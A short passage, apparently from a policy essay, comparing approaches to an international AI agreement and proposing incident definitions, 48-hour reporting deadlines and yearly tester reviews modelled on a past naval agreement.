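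| Effect on conduct | Earlier warnings | Delayed or cancelled models |
| Survival | Working habits among officials | Legal force, though members could still leave |

The layered approach is much more likely than the alternative, and it is closer to the naval agreement, which worked. But it could go on for years without obliging anyone to do anything. The naval agreement avoided this by starting with a short list of forbidden acts and a fixed date for reviewing them. A comparable AI agreement would start by defining a serious incident, setting a deadline of perhaps 48 hours for reporting one, and having testers meet yearly to examine cases that either side had missed or hidden. Neither government would have to slow down its laboratories to accept these terms, but both would first have to make their own companies report incidents to them.
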